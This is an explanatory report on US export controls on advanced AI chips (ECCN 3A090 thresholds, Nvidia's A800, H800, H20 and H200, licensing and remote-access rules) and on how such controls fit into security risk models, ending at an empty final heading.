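# Export controls on AI chips and models, and how they shape security risk models

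## How export controls work and what a security risk model contains

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or giving it to certain people, without a government licence. The United States has long applied such rules to weapons and dual-use goods. The Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* defines dual-use goods as products, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also applied export controls to the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models, chiefly to limit what Chinese companies can build.

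A government that worries about what others will do with AI has few points at which it can intervene. Researchers publish many of their methods, copying a program costs almost nothing, and engineers change employers and countries. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that officials can count. A few companies, including Nvidia and AMD, design most advanced chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. Training a leading model (feeding it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts it) also takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls on chips. In May 2025, BIS determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and mass-destruction weapons uses in China and other embargoed countries, according to the law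 firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

Export controls on chips have a weakness because someone on another continent can use a chip over a network.

### The statute and the regulations

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress delegated much of that power to the executive branch through this Act and several others. The Act requires the President to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country.

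Congress allows the government to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy. The government must also keep evaluating whether the controls harm American leadership in science and technology. Congress observed that when one country alone controls items that are widely available elsewhere, the controls generally do less to stop buyers from getting them. The case for a US control on chips therefore weakens as Chinese manufacturers learn to make good substitutes.

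The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS can change them quickly because the Act exempts it from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. Most of the AI chip rules are "interim final rules", which bind companies immediately, and BIS takes public comments afterwards.

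### Classifying a chip

An exporter begins by classifying the item. Each type of controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. A D in place of the A stands for software, and an E for technology.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 is a matter of arithmetic. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines by this formula:

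TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length to get the TPP. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter adds up the results for all processing units on the chip and leaves out any gain from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros.

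The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Only the area of logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors counts. The two measures together give the thresholds for data-centre chips:

| Part of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, by speed alone | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, by density | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
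| 3A090.b, mid-range speed | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, higher density | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The controls that apply to a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000 depend on its area. At 300 square millimetres, its performance density is about 6.7, and it falls under 3A090.a. At 500 square millimetres, the density is 4, and it falls under 3A090.b. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5, and 3A090 does not apply. The density test exists because a buyer can wire together many small, fast chips that would each fall below a limit on speed alone. Designers can get below the density thresholds by spreading the same speed over more silicon, though this costs more. Nvidia has redesigned products around successive versions of these limits, and the best-known examples are the A800, H800 and H20.

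TPP is also limited because it measures peak arithmetic speed and not how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which often determines how quickly a model answers users. BIS controls memory separately under entry 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

The chip's designer supplies all these numbers and may have reason to understate them. BIS therefore requires foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer belongs in 3A090.a. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry could rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS had approved or authorised. It could also rebut it with proof that the finished chip held fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided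 the packaging met conditions on who did it and where.

### Destinations, licences and review policies

Export controls also depend on who will receive the item, and where. The EAR sort countries into groups. The most important group for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), while the chip rules name Macau separately.

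Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, because a chip's location doesn't reliably show who controls it. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. After the Trump administration decided not to enforce a broader Biden-era rule, some exporters wondered whether this requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

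An export that requires a licence may still be allowed. The exporter applies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies judge the application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each transaction and may approve or refuse it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, if the exports meet a list of conditions. The presumption of denial still applies if a seller reexports the chips from a third country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a site elsewhere. Review policy also affects whether companies apply. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the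 change, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

### Uses, foreign factories, people and single companies

Classification and destination would miss a good deal on their own, and the EAR have four further tools that matter for AI.

End-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with an item. They apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by ignoring warning signs. These controls cover supercomputers, advanced chipmaking and military intelligence, and in November 2026 BIS added one for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries.

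The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that never enter the United States. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip to a European design, and a distributor in Singapore offers it to a buyer in Shanghai. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the seller first checks whether the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or was made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Essential equipment includes testing machines. Advanced foundries depend on American tools, so the chip nearly always meets this test. The seller then checks whether the chip meets 3A090 or a related entry. The November 2024 version also required that the seller knew the chip was going to one of a list of countries or to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, the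 current rule applies to destinations worldwide. A chip that meets all the conditions is "subject to the EAR", and the seller then works out whether the particular sale needs a licence.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. Congress included such releases in the Act's definition of "export", in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019). If a chip design company in California shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to China, but showing them to a permanent resident is not an export.

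The scope of "release" is uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not release. BIS took a similarly narrow view of rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR.

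The fastest tool is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter requires no public rulemaking and can stay confidential. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), recounts how BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one against two of Anthropic's AI models. In the 2018 Act, Congress asked for a system that is transparent, predictable and flexible enough to meet new threats. Is-informed letters make the system more flexible but less transparent and predictable.

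### The parts of a security risk model

Judging whether export controls make people safer requires an estimate of what would happen without them. A security risk model sets out that estimate in a structured way. It names an actor, the actor's goal, the resources the goal requires, the route by which the actor could get and use them, the safeguards along that route, the likelihood of success and the harm that would follow.

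In a hypothetical case, an intelligence service hires a company headquartered in China to build an AI model for breaking into foreign power grids. The company is the actor, and its goal is a model good enough for the job. Besides engineers and money, it needs 10,000 advanced chips for 100 days. The simplest route is to buy the chips from a distributor and install them in its own data centre. The safeguards are the licence requirement, the distributor's checks on its customers and, much later, the electricity companies' defences. The harm is the damage from blackouts. In the simplest version of the risk model, the analyst multiplies four quantities: the chance that the company tries, the chance that it gets what it needs, the chance that the remaining safeguards fail, and the size of the harm. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and many analysts would settle for "low" or "high". Writing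 them down separately still helps, because anyone defending a control must then say which quantity it changes.

Official documents contain partial versions of such a model. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the actors are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the resource is a large volume of computing power, and the route is through data centres abroad. (Because of an executive order, BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The harms include more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS also considers the goal, since it exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, which it does not regard as the same threat. In describing the threat, BIS does not estimate the probability of any of the harms, so a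 reader cannot tell how much risk the rule removes.

### Four ways a control can enter the model

A control can change several parts of the model at once, and the changes need not all reduce the risk.

An export control can reduce the actor's resources. The imaginary company's job takes a million chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 100 days. If the control leaves it with 2,000 chips, the same job takes 500 days. The delay of more than a year gives electricity companies time to repair weak points, but it doesn't prevent the job. The imaginary company might shorten the delay with domestic chips, more efficient training methods or a smaller model that is good enough.

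The company might also rent the computing power that it could not import. Until November 2026, US export controls did not forbid a data centre in, say, Malaysia from renting it to the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule to stop this. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and that the aim was to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Analysts can easily leave this kind of substitution out of an estimate. If a control cuts the company's chance of buying the chips from 50 per cent to 5 per cent but leaves a separate 20 per cent chance of renting enough computing power, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80),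 or 24 per cent, whereas an analyst who looks only at purchases will report 5 per cent.

Other controls let the goods through but add safeguards, as the January 2026 conditions for the H200 do. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, and the recipient must screen its customers for unauthorised use. If our company buys chips under such a licence, its resources grow, but so does the chance that someone notices what it is doing. The value of each safeguard depends on who carries it out. The laboratory may have no financial interest in the sale, but the buyer does the screening, and in this example the buyer is the company that the intelligence service has hired.

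Finally, a control can create a new risk for lawful users. Suppose a European electricity company uses an American AI model to find and repair flaws in its own software. If the US government bars the developer from serving foreigners, the company's engineers suddenly lose the tool. Attackers who have been building their own tools are unaffected, so a successful attack may become more likely. Americans can also lose access. After the June 2026 letter, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because, as Rozenshtein notes, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

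### The main US actions, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricts advanced chips, supercomputer uses and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrites ECCN 3A090.
- December 2024: a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) adds high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules.
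- 15 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, sets worldwide chip licensing and controls some model weights.
- 16 January 2025: BIS publishes the presumption for foundries.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).
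- 30 September 2025: BIS extends its blacklist of foreign companies to affiliates in which they own at least half; the Federal Register (2025) records a stay from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the licence requirement follows a buyer's headquarters.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
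- 19 November 2026: the rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

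## Chips designed to stay under the limits: the A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers. They are slower versions of AI chips it already sold elsewhere, with specifications just below the US limits at the time. After BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023, selling the A800 or H800 to China required a licence. In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to the H20, and a few months later it began granting H20 licences.

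### October 2022: speed and links between chips

In the first version of ECCN 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled a chip only if it met both of two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, not counting ordinary memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, also had to be at least 4,800, a measure BIS renamed TPP a year later. A chip that met only one condition needed no licence under this entry.

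BIS used the highest figures claimed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Nvidia rated its A100, launched in 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, about 4 per cent above the limit, and the A100's links to other chips ran at exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832, and its links run at 900 GB/s.

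Nvidia could have brought the A100 under the limit by slowing it slightly, but the H100 would have had to lose about 70 per cent of its speed. Nvidia instead brought both chips under the limit by slowing their links. The A800, announced in November 2022, is an A100 with links of 400 GB/s, and the H800, which followed in 2023, is an H100 with its links cut to the same speed. Both kept their full speed on AI calculations, so Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H800, which had more than three times the speed named in the rule. BIS had also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the forbidden bandwidth, so a software setting that customers could undo would not have been enough. Nvidia told reporters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

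The links matter because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. Suppose a step on A100s takes 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 milliseconds of waiting for data. On A800s the wait grows to 30 milliseconds, and training takes 10 per cent longer. If an H100 cluster starts from the same proportions, the cut from 900 to 400 GB/s makes the wait 45 milliseconds and training 25 per cent longer. Engineers can avoid part of the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating. The slower links therefore lengthened training only modestly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view. When it explained its next rule, it wrote that it had learned of additional chips that offered nearly the same capability for training AI models as the controlled ones.

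### October 2023: speed and density

BIS removed the bandwidth condition, as the National Law Review noted. From November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to put a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. The change immediately covered the A800 and H800, because Nvidia had not reduced their processing speed. BIS also added a performance density test.

The table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and die areas of about 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others.

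| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | 3A090 in October 2022 | 3A090 from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | covered | covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | not covered | covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | not covered | not covered |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which reached Chinese customers in 2024. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 296 × 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.91. The H20 is far below the limits of 3A090.a. It also falls outside both parts of 3A090.b, the entry for mid-range chips. The first part requires a TPP of at least 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points short. The second covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600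 and a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's density is too low.

The chip stays under the limits because of its large die as much as its low speed. At a TPP of 2,368, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have a density above 3.2, and the chip would fall under 3A090.b. BIS counts the full die area, including circuits that the designer has switched off, so Nvidia could use a die as large as the H100's and disable most of its arithmetic circuits.

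Exporters could sometimes sell chips covered by 3A090.b to China under a licence exception that BIS created. The exporter had to notify BIS of a planned sale and wait 25 days while several agencies reviewed the risk. If they objected, the exporter could not use the exception. Nvidia kept the H20 below the 3A090.b limits and avoided this review too, so the government had no routine occasion to stop H20 sales until it changed the requirement.

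The new test no longer included link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

The H20 is weak at arithmetic, with a TPP about 15 per cent of the H100's. Mobile World Live quoted a similar estimate of 14 per cent from Richard Windsor, founder of the industry blog Radio Free Mobile. But TPP and performance density do not count memory capacity or bandwidth, and the H20 exceeds a standard H100 in both. It has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 gigabytes at about 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

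Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, depends heavily on memory. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory and perform about two operations with each weight. Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, so that it fills 70 gigabytes. The chip can't write tokens faster than it can read those 70 gigabytes, nor faster than it can perform 140 billion operations. A simple calculation gives these ceilings for one chip:

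| Model of 70 billion weights, one chip | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one user, as limited by memory | 57 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, as limited by arithmetic | 2,100 | 14,100 |
| Time to process a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

For a single user, memory limits the speed of both the H20 and the H100, and the H20 is about a fifth faster. Most of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused.

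The H20's advantage shrinks as operators serve more people at once, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for many users' tokens. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The H100 is also much faster at reading long prompts, because a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together, which makes arithmetic speed the limit. However, the calculation leaves out the data that a chip keeps in memory about each conversation. This data takes up space and must be read again for every new token, which favours the H20. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes to spare, compared with 10 on the H100.

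### What a count of training power missed

An analyst who converts a Chinese company's chips into H100 equivalents gets very different results for training and for generating text. A stock of 10,000 H20s equals about 1,500 H100s in arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, but about 12,000 in memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text. An estimate based only on training would be roughly right about how long the company needs to build a new model, but could understate by a factor of eight how much text it can generate with a model it already has.

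The difference matters because many of the harms that worried the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) come from using models. In the 2023 rule, BIS named target recognition, battlefield decision-making and cyberattacks, and a year earlier it had named surveillance. Yet it described the change to 3A090 as a way to ensure that it controlled chips for AI training. That focus makes sense if an actor must train a model before using it, but less so if the actor can download a capable model whose weights another company has published. For that actor, the scarce resource is the computing power to run many copies, say to search for flaws in thousands of computer systems at once, and a limit on TPP does little to restrict that power.

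Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the training algorithm then strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A company with plenty of H20s could use them to generate the attempts and save its faster chips for the rest of the work.

The limits also applied to each chip and did not cap the number China could buy. According to NVIDIA (2025), H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025 came to $4.6 billion before the licence requirement. At an assumed price of $13,000 each, that is about 350,000 chips, with as much raw computing power as 53,000 H100s. The H20s would need far more electricity, space and networking than the H100s, and coordinating the extra chips would lose some of their speed. The 2023 rule therefore made training more expensive, but Chinese companies with enough money and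 data-centre space could still train models lawfully on H20s.

### December 2024: the control on memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory by adding entry 3A090.c, with a limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS explained that this memory is critical for both training and inference at scale because a fast processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. The main aim was to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported memory.

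Having learned from the earlier rounds, BIS limited bandwidth per square millimetre rather than total bandwidth, so that a manufacturer could not escape the limit by using more and smaller stacks. A stack that moves 800 GB/s and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Splitting it in two gives stacks that each move 400 GB/s over 55 square millimetres, with the same density. BIS also set the limit low enough to catch every stack then in production. A manufacturer could still design slower memory that stays under the limit, but it would lack most of what makes these stacks useful.

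In the same rule, BIS changed its definition of advanced memory chips, which it uses to control what chip factories may buy. The old definition depended on the spacing of features on the chip, so factories could fit in much more memory by using more compact cells or stacking layers without meeting the definition. BIS replaced the spacing test with limits on memory cell area and memory density.

The new control did not cover the memory inside the H20. BIS excluded memory already packaged with a processor if the finished product's main function was processing, reasoning that the controls on the finished product would be sufficient. They were sufficient for the H100, which required a licence to ship to China. But the H20 fell outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so Chinese companies that could no longer freely import memory stacks alone could still buy them attached to an H20.

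### April 2025: a licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government was now restricting chips for two features that Nvidia had been free to leave at full strength. It did this through a notice to the company and did not change the published thresholds.

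The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had restricted exports for such machines since October 2022, whatever the performance of the individual chip. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A customer could therefore buy each H20 lawfully and still break the rules by installing too many of them close together. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* wrote that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had put H20s into a site for training a large model, and that this very probably broke the supercomputer rule. This was the group's inference, and the quoted passage doesn't include a chip count or measurements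 of the facility.

Nvidia at first expected the new constraints on H20 exports to result in charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) said the change made a product line designed to comply with earlier curbs "essentially useless". Windsor thought Nvidia was unlikely to find other buyers for such a slow chip. A company that designs for a legal limit in one country takes this risk, because its inventory loses most of its value if the limit changes.

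The actual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. The charge cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, from 71.3 to 61.0 per cent. Nvidia still reported quarterly revenue of $44.1 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. According to The Energy Mag, a trade publication, Nvidia's highest revenue target for executive pay that year fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the H20 restriction. Its revenue for the year was $215.9 billion, well above both figures. Demand elsewhere more than made up for the lost sales in China, which weakens the argument that the restriction endangered Nvidia's ability to pay for research. One year's revenue is little guide to the position Nvidia might lose in China over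 a longer period.

AMD had designed the MI308, a reduced version of its MI300X, for the same market. Fortune (2025) reported that the April restrictions covered the MI308 too, and that AMD's shares fell 7.6 per cent in after-hours trading while Nvidia's fell almost 7 per cent. AMD estimated that its own charges could reach $800 million.

### Summer 2025: the reversal

The ban lasted about three months in practice. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would receive licences, and the first ones arrived in August. President Trump said that in return Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD agreed to the same share for the MI308. Fifteen per cent of the $8 billion in sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter would have been $1.2 billion.

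Lawyers questioned whether the government could make such an arrangement. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in the 2018 Act Congress barred BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The payment is also hard to fit into a security risk model. If an H20 might help a Chinese military laboratory, it would help just as much after Nvidia had paid 15 per cent of the price. The money could reduce the risk only if the government spent it on defences, which the government did not commit to do. A better security argument for the licences is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. This long-run argument would apply equally without a payment.

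After the reversal, Nvidia's H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, around one per cent of what the chip had earned in the weeks before the ban. The company blamed geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Assessments of the reversal therefore need to distinguish the computing power that Washington was willing to license from the much smaller amount that Chinese companies bought.

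### Evasion or compliance

Critics of these chips see them as evasion. In their view, BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and Nvidia made the smallest change that met the wording of the rule while preserving as much of that ability as possible. BIS leaned towards this reading in 2023, when it wrote that it was adding the density test "to prevent technical workarounds". That December, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers at a defence forum that if they redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could do AI with it, she would control it the very next day. The H20 remained on sale for more than a year after her warning.

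The opposing view is that Nvidia did what the government asked, and that if the H20 was too capable, BIS had measured the wrong thing. By setting a numerical limit, BIS also defined what companies could sell. In 2023, it described its approach to the 2022 controls as "calibrated" and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. After companies complained that the 2022 formula could be calculated in several ways, BIS held long discussions with its industry advisory committees and issued what it called clear, objective criteria. Nvidia openly told investors that the H20 was designed primarily for the Chinese market.

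The compliance reading is legally stronger, since Nvidia met the published limits and none of these designs involved false papers or hidden buyers. But the critics are right about the effect, because each redesign gave up only what the current rule required. The A800 and H800 lost link speed but kept their full arithmetic speed, and the H20 lost arithmetic speed but kept fast links and memory. An estimate of how much a new threshold will reduce China's computing power should therefore account for the best chip a manufacturer could build just below it, since simply removing the banned chips from the total will overstate the reduction.

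The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make redesign harder by writing vaguer rules. The April 2025 notice was vaguer, because a chip designer can't easily tell what "combination" of memory and link speed would match an H20. This discourages companies from designing chips that fall just under the limits, but it also leaves honest exporters unsure which products need a licence. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS returned to published numbers and set a ceiling of 6,500 GB/s on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

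## The H200: selling a stronger chip to China on conditions

The H200 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia sells worldwide. It has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, almost seven times the H20's. Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, with a capacity of 141 gigabytes and a read speed of about 4,800 GB/s. At that speed, one H200 could run the 70-billion-weight model used earlier at up to about 69 tokens per second for a single user, about a fifth more than an H20. A Chinese company that swapped its H20s for H200s could train models much faster but generate text only a little faster.

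Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow the shipments, according to the timeline in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026). BIS's new rule took effect on 15 January 2026. In the rule, BIS called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but it did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies would gain.

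### Which chips qualify

The rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The table compares four chips with these limits, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | case by case |
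| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

The MI325X is only 81 points under the speed limit, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit existing products. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's, fails both tests. BIS set no limit on the speed of links between chips, so an H200 sold to China keeps its full 900 GB/s. The exporter only has to report that speed, along with memory capacity and peak power consumption.

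### The cap at half of US volume

The rule also limits quantity, which the thresholds of 2022 and 2023 never did. In the introduction to the rule, BIS describes the cap as half of the product's shipments to customers in the United States. The binding text counts total TPP instead:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The two versions give the same answer for a single product because every unit has the same TPP. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the application date. Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1.6 million H200s to American customers and 300,000 to China. The cap would be 800,000, so Nvidia could apply to send another 500,000.

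This formula removes most of the incentive to design a chip just for China, because a product with no American customers has a cap of zero. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, so a quietly modified H200 would attract questions. Nvidia's earlier approach of designing chips for the Chinese market, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20, would fail under these conditions.

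The cap is also looser than it sounds because the count is cumulative, so an older chip that has sold well for two years starts with a large allowance. Each product has its own allowance, and the rule sets no combined limit. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a modest goal, and American companies can easily meet it by buying Blackwell chips, which China cannot buy.

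### Supply, testing and customers

An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips, including models other than the one it wants to export. It must also certify that it will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

These promises are hard to check because nobody can observe what a foundry would have made if China had ordered nothing. A strict reading might block every sale while Nvidia has a backlog, although BIS tells exporters to take "normal lead times" into account. If American customers expect to wait nine months for a new chip, an exporter can argue that a nine-month wait is not a delay.

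The testing condition is more concrete, requiring an independent laboratory to sample each shipment and confirm the chip's speed, memory and links. These tests can establish that a shipment contains H200s, but not how the buyer will use them. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use it until they find another.

BIS relies on exporters to check their customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, and that no such user will get remote access. It must also describe the buyer's screening procedures and the physical security of the site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS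 agrees.

Taken literally, the condition on weights would cover models that companies release openly. Alibaba and Tencent both publish the weights of some of their models. If they published a model trained on licensed H200s, its weights would be available to users not named in any license application. The rule does not mention publication, and BIS would need to know which chips the company had used before it could object. That would be difficult to check from Washington, because the training records belong to the Chinese company.

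### How the government takes its share

The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that the government would take up to 25 per cent of the revenue from the sales. The government collects this money through a tariff. The BIS rule does not include the payment itself, but it ensures that the tariff applies.

Foundries in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, which could be shipped directly to China. But BIS allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there, so they have to enter the country first. Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that the inspection would make any H200 under the programme subject to a 25 per cent import tariff.

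The 25 per cent tariff applies to a chip's import value, so it may not equal a quarter of the sale price. If an importer declares a chip at $20,000 and Nvidia sells it to a Chinese customer for $27,000, the tariff is $5,000, or 18.5 per cent of the revenue. Routing the chips through the United States also avoids the legal objections to the government's share of H20 sales, since a tariff on imports is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee. An opponent could argue that the government required the import in order to tax the export, but Nvidia has little reason to bring that case because it depends on the same government for its licences.

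### What Washington approved and what Beijing let in

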